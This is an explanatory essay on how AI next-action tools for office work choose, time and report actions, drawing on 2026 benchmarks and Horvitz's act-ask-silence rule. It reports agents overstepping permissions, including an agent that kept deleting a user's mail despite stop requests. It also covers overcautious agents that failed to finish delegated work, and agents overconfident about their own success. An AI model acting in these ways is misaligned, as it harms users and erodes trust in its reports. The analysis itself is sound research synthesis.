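All four commercial models did better in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, than in their own developer's coding harness. The difference was 21 percentage points for Claude Opus 5. The models with downloadable weights showed no such pattern, and Oh and colleagues don't isolate which feature of OpenClaw helped. A company choosing a next-action tool should test the whole product, because a score for the model inside it could be much too high or too low.

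The main runs also had reasoning switched off, so the scores are probably too low for products that let a model reason before it acts. The only evidence of how much too low comes from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the highest reasoning setting raised the pass rate from 10% to 17.2% and a medium setting did slightly better. Moving the same model to OpenClaw with reasoning off raised the rate from 10% to 25.6%, so the harness mattered more than reasoning, at least for this model. There is no such result for Claude Opus 5.

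The more capable of the 23 combinations generally chose better. Oh and colleagues measured task capability by how well an agent spots needs and does the work, and the combinations' average scores for capability and choosing well have a correlation of about 0.76. Across single runs, they found a correlation of only 0.31, but each run has just one pass-or-fail choice, so chance hides much of any relationship. Good work in a particular run is weak evidence that the agent chose well in that run.

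### What a deadline rule would score

The earliest-deadline-first rule should get all ten choices right, because only one task in each pair is due before the next opportunity. An agent that had found both tasks and their deadlines would only need to compare two dates. The hard part is noticing that the tasks compete at all. Judging by the scores, most models seem either to lack this skill or not to use it unprompted.

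At 9:00, Dana can meet both deadlines with any of three task orders, which differ only in their cost of delay. Proactivity-Gym includes no choice like that, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a tool could recognise the value of a half-hour approval with no due date. Oh and colleagues call their measure a first step and suggest adding tasks of varying length and changing budgets.

### Choices that follow the wrong cue

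Other tests from 2026 take different approaches, mostly with older models. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning and one budget to divide among them. Every problem was worth the same, so a model had to work out which ones it could solve within the budget. The team also ran each model on each problem alone with various budgets, and used the results to calculate how it could best have split the shared budget.

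In 71 of 72 comparisons, six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored lower than they would have with the best split of their budget across problems. In the tests without tools, the shortfall averaged 1.16 correct answers out of six. No one could reliably match the best split, because calculating it requires knowing beforehand which attempts will succeed. But when the budget was only slightly tight, at least three of the six models would also have done better in the tests without tools by dividing it equally. This comparison somewhat favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of several earlier attempts succeeded within the limit.

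The problems were in random order, yet without tools every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first. When the budget was very tight, the models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 17%. If a next-action tool has the same weakness, Dana's top task could depend on which message the software happened to load first. Developers can easily check for this by shuffling the queue and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

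In programming, all three models tested with this instruction did better when told to look briefly at every problem before working further on any of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 2.6 correct answers to 4.1. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the same instruction sometimes made results worse, perhaps because a quick look at a proof reveals less than running a program does.

High pay can also mislead a model. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models choose which contracts to accept while running a start-up for a simulated year. About 32% of the contracts on offer came from clients who paid well but secretly increased the work after the contract was accepted, so the company nearly always missed the deadline and paid a penalty. For half the models, these contracts made up more than 32% of those they accepted, which is worse than choosing at random. The models could have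 learned from their failures which clients to avoid. Their notes were their only memory beyond the last 20 turns, but in two-thirds of the runs they never wrote down a client to avoid.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned $200,000 into an average of $1.27 million, so some models can choose well over a long period. For Dana's tool, the equivalent of a bad client might be a colleague who marks every request as urgent. The tool would need to remember how those requests turned out.

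### Picking out the one problem that matters

In an earlier test, PROBE, Pasternak and colleagues hid a single problem in each set of documents. The models' best score for naming the problem was 0.43, slightly higher than their best score for the remedy, 0.40. A model got full marks for naming the problem only if it got every detail right, and half marks if it got just the essential details right.

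When the five models in the error analysis failed to name the problem, they got the underlying cause wrong in 65% to 85% of cases and the people involved wrong in 47% to 78%. When they named the problem correctly, only about a tenth of their remaining errors came from choosing the wrong kind of action. Mistakes about the people involved are particularly harmful when ranking tasks, because how much harm a delay does often depends on who is waiting for whom.

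PROBE has only one real problem per case, so a model never has to rank problems. *TIDE* (2026) describes 30 workspaces built the same way but with four to six problems each. Four models scored 14% to 48% at identifying these problems in a single pass, because they tended to settle on the most obvious ones. They scored 36% to 70% when they searched in up to ten rounds, with a list of what they had already found and examples of common problem types.

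The score still depends on how many problems a model finds, regardless of order. But a tool that stops after one pass will choose only from what stood out, and may never consider a less noticeable request such as Dana's approval. Searching again before ranking seems sensible, though it uses more of the budget.

### Choosing by somebody else's priorities

The right choice between clashing meetings depends on the user's values. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models manage the calendars of ten invented users, each with 104 clashes over a year. For each clash, the model had to keep one of five overlapping meetings and was then told which one the user would have kept. Each user followed fixed principles that the model couldn't see.

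GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time, so the model was fairly good at identifying which meetings usually matter. But it hardly learned the individual user's principles. Its error rate was only about 9% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first, and some other models got worse.

Li and colleagues then trained a model to keep and revise a short list of the user's priorities, which reduced the average error rate by 55% compared with the strongest alternative. This suggests that the weakness is partly due to training. But the invented users were unusually easy to learn from because they never changed their minds and always gave feedback.

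### When another model does the grading

Developers often use one language model to grade another, as Proactivity-Gym does. Its two judges graded the agent's choices and also rated how much the user would trust the agent, from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.25 for trust, even though it went exactly as far as the user wanted in only 52.4% of tasks. It also received 4.7 for being understandable and 4.6 for competence.

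Those two ratings may be fair, because an agent that changes a calendar without permission can still do it competently and explain it clearly. The 4.3 for reliability is harder to justify. Across all runs, the trust ratings correlated much more strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) than with whether the agent had respected the user's limits (0.23). People in the same project's human study reacted far more strongly to an agent that overstepped.

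In many of these mismatches, the agents were too cautious. When the user had fully delegated a task, the agents ended without a valid attempt at it 77% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 46% of the time. The judges gave high marks despite both kinds of mismatch, so a developer who relied on their scores could unknowingly release a tool that asks too often or too rarely.

Simpler checks can also miss a bad choice when the result is polished. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes an agent that sorted a user's email into a digest. The digest passed every automatic check, including one for a column of priorities, but the agent had ranked the messages by a stored preference that conflicted with what this user wanted. It scored zero on all three questions about the user's priorities.

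### Missing comparisons

None of these studies compares models with people doing the same prioritising. The 30 participants in Oh and colleagues' study judged what agents had done and didn't sort the tasks themselves. In PROBE, three people scored well above the models, averaging 0.71 for naming the problem and 0.67 for choosing the remedy. But they worked from summaries of about 1,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word) with the irrelevant documents removed, while the models had to read about 100,000 tokens. Their scores for naming the problem also varied widely, at 0.86, 0.82 and 0.46.

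Research in medicine comes closest to testing models against human judgment. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two patients' messages is more urgent. For most of the messages, a language model inferred the urgency from a clinician's reply, so a patient sent to the emergency department counted as more urgent than one told to rest at home. For two inboxes of 30 messages each, clinicians compared every pair directly. The models did worse when two messages were closer in urgency, and a small model trained for the task beat a general one 15 times its size.

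This measures agreement with clinicians, so it can't show whether a model chooses better than they do. It also covers only medical urgency, but the method would suit a work queue. Dana could say which of two tasks should come first far more easily than she could give each one a value, and ten tasks make only 45 pairs. Gatto and colleagues also have their main model compare each pair in both orders, which reduces the effect of message order.

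There also seem to be no published Proactivity-Gym scores for later models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. These models may well do better than those in the table, but that isn't certain, since GPT-6.1 Sol finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol on AutoBuddy-Bench.

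## When should it act, ask or stay silent?

Suppose the tool has found the customer's question, put it first and drafted an answer. It can now send the answer, ask Dana whether to send it, or leave the draft in her mailbox and say nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out a rule for this choice for LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to put any meeting it mentioned into the calendar.

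The rule starts from the probability that the user wants the action, written here as *p*. Suppose a right act saves Dana 10 minutes, a wrong one costs her 5 minutes to undo, and doing nothing leaves her where she was. Acting then gains 10 × *p* minutes on average and loses 5 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or one in three. In general, acting is better than staying silent when

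*p* > cost of a wrong act ÷ (cost of a wrong act + gain from a right one).

Horvitz then adds the option of asking. Suppose a question takes Dana 1 minute and she always answers it correctly. Asking gains her 10 × *p* − 1 minutes on average, which is better than silence if *p* is above 0.1. Acting without asking saves her that minute but risks a 5-minute mistake, so it is better than asking only if 5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* is above 0.8.

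Now suppose the tool is deciding whether to send an email, and one sent to the wrong person takes ten hours, or 600 minutes, to fix. The lower threshold doesn't change, because asking a question doesn't send the email. But acting is better than asking only if 600 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, so the tool has to be more than 99.8% sure.

| Cost of a wrong act | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
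| 5 minutes | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| 600 minutes | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.998 | Above 0.998 |

A tool that is 95% sure should therefore file a document without asking, but ask before it sends an email.

### What an undo button is worth

Suppose the tool is 95% sure about each of 100 emails, and each mistake would take 600 minutes of Dana's time. Following the rule, it asks about all of them and saves her 850 minutes. A better model that was 99% sure, and right that often, would still have to ask every time, and would save her 890. If instead the email program made mistakes easy to undo, so that each took only 5 minutes, the original tool could send everything without asking and save her 925. In this example, making mistakes easy to undo saves more time than preventing four-fifths of them.

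Average accuracy also doesn't show which tasks a tool gets wrong. Suppose two tools are each right 95 times in 100. Dana loses 25 minutes if all five of a tool's mistakes are in filing documents, but 620 minutes if four are in filing and one is in sending email.

An undo button helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose the email program holds each message for ten minutes, and Dana catches nine out of ten wrong ones, losing 5 minutes on each. The tenth still takes up 600 minutes, so a wrong email takes up 64.5 minutes on average, and the tool should send without asking only when it is more than 98.4% sure. That threshold is much closer to 99.8% than to 80%.

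A tool can also reduce the harm from mistakes by doing less, which Horvitz recommends when a program is unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest. Dana's tool could similarly prepare a draft that she sees only if she opens the customer's message. Suppose a wanted draft saves her 6 minutes and an unwanted one wastes 12 seconds. Preparing it is then the best choice when *p* is between about 0.03 and 0.21, which covers many cases where the tool would otherwise have stayed silent or interrupted her with a question.

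### What the rule needs to know

LookOut offered only one kind of help, and estimated *p* with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. A next-action tool has to estimate *p* for thousands of different actions. A language model can output a confidence estimate, but the rule works only if that estimate matches how often the model is right.

The match is especially hard to check where it matters most. To be reasonably certain that a tool makes fewer than one mistake in 600 emails, Dana would need to see it send about 1,800 in a row without a mistake. At ten emails a week, that takes about three and a half years, and the company will have replaced the model long before then.

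The tool also needs to know how much harm a mistake would do, which it can rarely learn from the messages. Sending a contract clause to the wrong customer might do no harm, or it might lose the account. Much of the harm may fall on people other than Dana, so a tool that learns only from her reactions will underestimate it.

Users or designers can avoid some of this by setting the thresholds directly, as LookOut allowed. The approval rules in today's products are a crude way of doing so. The products always ask before sending email or spending money, which in effect sets the confidence threshold for those actions above 99.9%.

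Staying silent can also hurt the user, and the harm changes during the day. Horvitz points out that it grows when the user is rushed, which lowers the threshold for acting. At 11:45, with the customer's answer due at noon, the right action might be worth 110 minutes to Dana instead of 10. The tool should then ask even if there is only a 1% chance that she wants its help.

But Dana may be in a meeting. If there is only an even chance that she sees the question before noon, asking loses half its value. If a mistake still counts as a loss of 600 minutes, the tool should now send the answer without asking when it is more than about 91% sure. If a fixed rule made it always ask, the customer would get nothing by noon half the time. Dana should probably decide in advance whether she wants the tool to take that chance.

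The loss from asking a question also depends on which tasks it delays. At 9:00, a question that takes one minute of Dana's time delays all three tasks, which together lose 170 units an hour, so asking loses about 2.8 units. After 10:30, if she has followed Smith's rule, only the report is left, and the same question loses about 1.3 units. The loss is larger if the question breaks her concentration. If the question takes more than 3 minutes and 20 seconds of her time in total, asking is never the best choice for an act that takes 5 minutes to undo. The tool should then either act or stay silent, depending on whether *p* is above one in three.

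Horvitz designed LookOut to ask at a good moment. He measured how long people looked at an email before they opened the calendar, found that they took longer over long messages, and made the program wait longer for those. If the user ignored a question, it disappeared. Many approval requests today stop the work until somebody answers, which makes them harder to ignore and more disruptive.

### Too early and too far

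The best evidence on how well current models make this choice comes from *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which tests them using simulated mailboxes, calendars, chats and wallets for 50 invented people. In each of its 400 scenarios, a need gradually appears. For example, a calendar entry for a trip might lead the model to check a list of supplies and find that something is missing. That could justify a reminder without giving the model permission to buy anything.

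The researchers stopped each scenario at various points. The model saw everything that had happened up to then, could look through the person's files and messages, and had to respond once or stay silent. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They accepted a response if it was useful, well timed, supported by the evidence and within the person's authority, and accepted silence if nothing needed doing yet.

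Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% of its responses accepted. The table shows seven of the ten models. All the figures are percentages of a model's responses, and a response can count as both too early and too far.

| Model | Accepted | Stayed silent | Wrongly silent | Too early | Too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9 | 30.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
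| Grok 4.7 | 65.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 24.3 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 26.3 | 14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 17.3 |

Annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 61.20% of those came too early, went too far, or both. They rejected only 218 because the model stayed silent when it should have helped. The two best models stayed silent far more often than the other five in the table, and about three-quarters of their silences were correct.

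Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked that restraint. At 623 moments where both Gemini models responded, it stepped in much more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 6 percentage points from slightly more accepted interventions but lost 21 by speaking when it should have waited. Qwen 3.8-27B, however, stepped in far more often than the smaller Qwen 3.5-9B and did better overall, mainly because it gave more adequate help.

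The 61% figure depends partly on the test's design. Every scenario includes moments when it is too soon to act, and the sample covers early and late moments about equally, so models had many chances to act too early. The share could be quite different in an ordinary office. Also, only one annotator judged each response, and the annotators had similar backgrounds. Someone who likes to plan ahead might welcome a reminder that another person finds premature.

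All ten models stayed silent more often when the need was an optional benefit than when something required for a later activity was missing. The rule recommends this, since a smaller gain raises the threshold. The size of the difference varied widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent in 39% of the optional cases and 17% of the others, while Qwen 3.8-27B stayed silent in 0.5% of the optional cases and none of the others.

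Good timing didn't guarantee the right amount of help. Of the reminders that annotators rejected despite good timing, 53% offered too little. One reminder to free a stuck household panel included no contact for a repair service, while a better model's reminder included an instruction not to pry it and a way to get it repaired. Of the well-timed executions that annotators rejected, 76% went too far. In one scenario, the stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8-27B sent only those words, but Claude Opus 5.5, which had read the same restriction, added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning.

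In three-quarters of the cases where a model carried something out at the right time but went too far, users accepted a more modest response from another model at the same moment. This supports Horvitz's advice to do less when in doubt. Yet the models prepared something for later use in only 4% of responses, while they alerted the user in 69% and carried something out in 16%.

Reading more before responding also seems to help. Annotators accepted 59% of models' reminders when the models had opened relevant files or records, compared with 41% when they hadn't. Part of that gap arises because better models read more, but about 9 percentage points remained when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moments and adjusted for differences between models. In the rule, reading another file can move *p* closer to 0 or 1 without taking any of Dana's time, so a tool should usually look for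 the answer itself before asking her.

### Asking when it could finish

In HALO, models seem to act too readily, but other tests have found that they hold back too much. In AutoBuddy-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask in 41% of its executions, even though it already had permission. In Proactivity-Gym, agents made no valid attempt in most cases where the user had fully delegated the task. They were better at matching the wishes of users who wanted to review everything than of users who wanted the work done.

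These results conflict less than they seem to. Most responses in HALO were alerts, so a model could count as too eager just for speaking up too soon. In Proactivity-Gym, a model could count as too timid for making a suggestion when the user had told it to go ahead. A model that nearly always says something but rarely finishes anything would do badly on both tests. Under the rule, its threshold for asking is too low and its threshold for acting is too high.

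That explanation is incomplete, because some models in HALO also did more than they were allowed to. Developers can't fix both faults by making a model generally bolder or more cautious. A more cautious Claude Opus 5.5 might have stopped to ask about the "kitchen sneakers" message, although it had permission to send a message and only had to keep to the wording.

A needless question wastes little time when Dana is at her desk. If the tool is 95% sure of an act that takes 5 minutes to undo, asking loses her 45 seconds on average. The same question can waste far more time at night. If the tool stops at 23:00 to ask which template to use for the report, and Dana answers at 9:00, she has lost ten hours in which it could have written a draft. It would do better to pick the likelier template, finish the draft and mention the choice in the morning.

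### Help that can wait until morning

People seem to value overnight help highly, even when it is imperfect. Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals who knew AI models well to judge agents in 14 scenarios. In three scenarios, an agent could help at once by using something the person needed for their current task. Participants accepted that help only 26.7% of the time, although the work was correct. When the agent did the work overnight and left mistakes for the person to fix in the morning, they accepted it 97.8% of the time and were willing to spend about 20 minutes on the corrections.

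The first figure mostly reflects how much AI allowance the immediate help would use, so it is weak evidence about interruptions themselves. In one scenario, the user had 10 points of allowance left and needed 8 of them to finish a job application due that evening. The agent offered to spend 6 points writing a work history for the next application. Declining was the obvious choice, since accepting would have left only 4 points for the application due that evening.

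A third comparison is more informative about interruptions. The immediate help threatened no deadline, used nothing the person needed and took ten minutes to review, yet participants preferred to have it done overnight 64.4% of the time. One participant who preferred immediate help explained that work done while the person sleeps can go in the wrong direction with nobody there to correct it. That is a good reason to limit overnight work to things Dana can throw away in the morning, such as drafts.

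The study also measured how trust changes when an agent oversteps. Participants read logs of a simulated week and rated their trust from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, the user of a language-class app had told the agent to get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar. The agent asked first on day 2, but on day 4 it added a 15-minute review session and a reminder without asking, then reported what it had done. The session was correct and didn't clash with anything.

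Average trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43 in the sequence where an agent respected the user's wishes, ignored them once and then respected them again. Participants rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate, at 4.71, but one commented that nothing guaranteed it wouldn't ignore the user's wishes again. Across the logs, trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes and rose by 1.27 when it started again.

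Participants minded agents that asked too often less than agents that overstepped. In 68.3% of comparisons where the user required approval, they chose an agent that asked but left something out over one that did complete work without permission. In 85% of comparisons where the user had delegated the task, they preferred complete work from an agent that asked needlessly. However, one participant stopped trusting an agent that twice asked for approval after the user had told it not to.

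The participants were reading about an imaginary user's week, so they had nothing at stake and no long record of good work to set against one mistake. Trust in a tool that people have used for a year might fall less, or recover faster. But if the pattern holds, the rule should count more than the time it takes to undo a wrong act. Suppose one unwanted calendar entry takes Dana 5 minutes to fix and also makes her require approval for the next 50 actions, at a minute each. The mistake then takes up 55 minutes of her time, and the tool should have acted without asking only if it was more than 98% sure, instead of 80%.

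### When approvals form a queue

So far we have assumed that each question places a fixed burden on Dana. But if a tool drafts most of her work and leaves her to check it, the checks form a queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (May 2026) modelled this situation in *Queue & AI* and found that AI can reduce the average time people spend on each task while making tasks wait longer before anyone starts them.

In the main example, people need an average of one hour to do a task by hand, and the time varies little. With AI, they spend half an hour checking a draft. That finishes the task for 85% of drafts, but in the other 15% the check misses a mistake that later takes an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes to correct. The average time with AI is therefore 51 minutes, a saving of nine minutes per task.

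The wait depends on more than that average, because one very long task holds up everything behind it. If tasks arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour and the team works on one at a time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average wait = λ × *S* ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × *m*)),

where *m* is the average time per task and *S* is the average of the squared times. Squaring gives long tasks extra weight. *S* is 1.10 for manual work and about 1.63 with AI.

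If an average of 0.5 tasks arrive an hour, a task waits 33 minutes when people do the work by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when manual work would keep the team busy 76% of the time, the wait is shorter with AI because the nine minutes saved per task outweigh the delays from occasional long corrections. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is nearly five hours by hand and just over three with AI.

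This wait excludes the time people spend on the task itself, and including that time nearly removes AI's disadvantage. With a task every two hours, both routes take about 93 minutes from arrival to completion, and AI is at most about a minute slower at any arrival rate. The example is therefore a good reason to measure corrections as well as drafting time, but weak evidence that AI delays work. If corrections were rarer but longer, with the same average, the delay would be worse.

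The model also doesn't account for the order of tasks. A next-action tool could shorten the average wait by putting the quick checks first, though it couldn't easily predict which drafts would come back for correction. The numbers in the example are illustrative, so a company would have to measure its own.

To help an overloaded team, AI must first reduce the total demand on people's time. Checking and correcting its draft must be expected to take less time than doing the task by hand, and AI must draft enough of the tasks. If 1.1 one-hour tasks arrive every hour, the backlog from manual work grows without limit. In the example, the team can keep up only if AI drafts at least 61% of the tasks, regardless of how fast it writes.

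Congestion also changes which drafts people check. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that reviewers can roughly see how risky a draft is, and weigh the harm of a missed mistake against the delay that checking causes to everything else. In one of their examples, reviewers check any draft with more than about an 11% chance of containing a mistake. When risky drafts become more common, checking takes longer, the queue grows, and the threshold rises to about 33%. Reviewers would then skip a draft with a 25% chance of containing a mistake, which they would have checked before. In this model, they skip it because each minute of checking now holds up more work, not because they are tired or careless.

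### Clicking yes

The threshold rule assumed that Dana answers every question correctly, but real reviewers get tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, describes people who became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were rushed. Researchers call this approval fatigue.

Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompting them, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine without showing what the script will do. These are programmers' tools,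 and an assistant for office work should need far fewer approvals, but users would feel the same pressure to turn off prompts if it asked about every email.

An experiment suggests that people often approve AI agents' actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the condition that relied on human approval through permission prompts approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than prompts did.

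The thresholds change a lot when the user's answers are imperfect. Suppose Dana approves every right email and 40% of the wrong ones, and each wrong email sent loses 600 minutes. On average, asking then gains 10 × *p* minutes, but it takes 1 minute and loses another 240 × (1 − *p*) through the wrong emails she approves. Asking is better than silence only when *p* is above 0.964, compared with 0.1 when her answers are perfect.

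So a tool that is 90% sure about an email shouldn't ask a tired Dana to approve it. It should leave a draft, or ask a question that she can't answer by reflex, such as which of two people should receive it. The 40% figure comes from an experiment with seven overreaching actions and may be too high or too low for office email. But even if Dana approved only one wrong email in ten, the threshold for asking would be 0.87.

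A tool that learns from approvals can make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving, so it is weak evidence that trust has grown. If Dana clicks yes forty times without reading, the tool may raise *p* as if she nearly always wanted this kind of action, and stop asking. An occasional approval given after she edits the action or spends a minute reading it is probably better evidence of what she wants than many instant ones.

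*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt agents more often. Rather than simply becoming careless, they may be moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That suits tasks where Dana can see a mistake before it does harm, but it doesn't help when a message goes to the wrong customer and Dana only finds out from the reply.

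Products are starting to separate actions by risk. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an option to approve low-risk actions in advance, while riskier ones may still need confirmation. This matches the rule well, as long as OpenAI and the user agree on what is low-risk. Confirmation prompts could also state whether an action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, so Dana knows which ones to read carefully.

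In *Vibe Check*, an early review of dots for the media company Every, Shipper (2026) describes rescheduling a flight when his dot warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he hadn't read yet. The warning was well timed because he was already working on the flight, so it hardly distracted him, and it would have been much less useful an hour later. But over several days of testing he also had frequent problems with permissions and dropped messages, and a question the user never receives has the same effect as silence. He advised most readers to wait a week or two.

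An agent can also lose the instruction to ask. In February 2026, a user named Summer Yue told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. According to a post by Willison (2026), the agent kept clearing out old mail while she repeatedly told it to stop. A permission setting that let the agent read and label her mail, but not delete it, would still have applied after the record was condensed.

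## What happens when it is confident and wrong?

A next-action tool can do something it shouldn't, or fail to raise something it should. If Dana's tool sends a contract clause to the wrong customer, the message is in her sent mail, the customer may complain, and she can work out what happened. If the tool never raises the customer's question, her 9:00 list looks the same as if no customer had written.

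Finding missing tasks also takes far longer than finding wrong ones. Suppose the tool has read 270 messages, listed four tasks and missed a fifth. Dana can check the four in a few minutes by opening the message each one came from. To find the fifth, she may have to read all the other 266, which is the work she wanted to avoid. If she read 20 of them at random, she would have about a 7.5% chance of finding it.

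### One wrong line at 9:00

Suppose again that no message mentions the three blocked colleagues, so the tool puts the design approval last. It labels the approval "Routine sign-off, nobody waiting", but it has only failed to find a message about anyone waiting, which is much weaker evidence than the label suggests.

Dana follows the list. She answers the customer at 10:00, two hours early, and finishes the report at 14:00, three hours early. She approves the design at 14:30, five hours later than she could have, and her colleagues have spent that time idle or on less useful work.

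By evening, the tool's log shows three finished tasks, two deadlines met and three accepted suggestions, with nothing that would lead it to rank the next approval differently. The colleagues noticed the delay, but to them it looks as if Dana was slow. If they complain, it will be to her, and probably not about her software. To find the tool's mistake, she would have to connect their complaint with one line on a list she read that morning.

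Nothing went wrong after 9:00. A better report draft or a faster answer to the customer would hardly have helped the three colleagues. If the tool had instead approved an outdated design by itself, they would probably have noticed the error within minutes of opening the design.

### What confidence adds

"Nobody waiting" and "No message shows whether anyone is waiting" rest on the same evidence, but only the second shows Dana where her own knowledge could help. It might remind her of what a colleague told her yesterday.

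Confidence also affects whether the tool asks before acting. Under the threshold rule, a tool may send an email without asking if its confidence is above 99.8%, because a wrong email takes Dana 600 minutes to fix. Suppose a tool has 99.9% confidence in its emails, but only 95% of them are right. Sending them without asking loses Dana an average of 20.5 minutes per email, while asking first would save her 8.5.

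The same overconfidence does no harm when the tool files documents, where being right 95% of the time is enough to act without asking. So calibration, the match between a tool's confidence and how often it is right, matters most for actions that are hardest to reverse.

### How well agents predict their own success

In most measurements from 2026, agents were overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested agents on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard changes to real software. After each attempt, an agent that could read the files but not run the tests estimated the chance that the attempt had succeeded.

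| Model family | Average estimate | Actual success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% | 38 |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% | 55 |
| Claude | 61% | 27% | 34 |

Before starting, the Gemini agent put its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates were almost useless for telling easy tasks from hard ones. Agents were also 5.5 times as likely to predict success confidently on a failed task as to doubt a successful one, and overconfidence is the more dangerous error because it discourages checking.

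The gaps may be smaller for office work, since these tasks were unusually difficult. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) offers weak support for this. Models estimated their chance of success on two sets of command-line tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated by 38 and 41 points. A vendor that uses a small model to screen mail more cheaply should therefore be wary of that model's confidence.

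Confidence estimates that are too high can still help rank items. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of getting agents to state their confidence. All three gave figures above the actual success rate, but the figures helped separate likely successes from likely failures. Dana could use such figures to decide which of ten drafts to read first, but not whether the best one is safe to send unread.

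A developer can partly correct the tool's confidence ratings by comparing them with results. If only 60% of the drafts rated at 90% turned out right, the tool should treat a 90% rating as 60%. But the developer needs a record of how each case turned out, and missed tasks seldom get recorded.

Other remedies have had some success. In the SWE-bench Pro study, agents told to look for faults in the finished work had the best calibration. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimated confidence from the whole record of an agent's run instead of asking the agent. Their method did better on eight benchmarks than the existing methods they compared it with.

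*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for confidence that matched the outcome. The agent learned to predict early which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at them. However, it didn't reliably learn to predict which attempts at the same task would fail, and the clear results came from two text-based environments. For Dana, such a tool might learn that contract questions are risky but not detect that today's answer is wrong.

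All these studies test an agent's ability to predict whether it will complete a task somebody has given it. A next-action tool must also estimate how likely it is that the approval should come before the report, and none of the studies tests that. The tool also cannot give a confidence figure for a task it never found.

### How people respond

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it includes overlooking what the machine leaves out. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right about when to respond. When the aid failed to prompt them, these students responded to about 59% of events, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Some also followed wrong prompts that contradicted instruments they knew to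 be reliable.

A tool can still leave Dana better off overall. Suppose she would miss 10% of her tasks on her own and the tool misses 5%. If she stops reading her mail and relies on the tool, she misses 5%. If she kept reading as carefully as before, and her misses were unrelated to the tool's, she would miss only 0.5%. Automation bias would waste about half the possible benefit, which is easy to overlook because her results have improved.

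Siegler (2026) describes this change in his own habits in *Blame My AI Agent*. At first he checked his inbox as well as the agents' summaries, but after a few months he became comfortable relying on the summaries alone. He thinks the agents are very good at finding what matters, but he rejects every reply they draft because he wants to know what goes out in his name. Rejecting the drafts protects him well against sending a wrong email, but hardly helps when the agents miss an email he needed to see.

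The wording of an answer can make people check it more. In a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. The benefit also depends on doubt appearing in the answers that are more likely to be wrong, and the calibration results make it uncertain whether it would.

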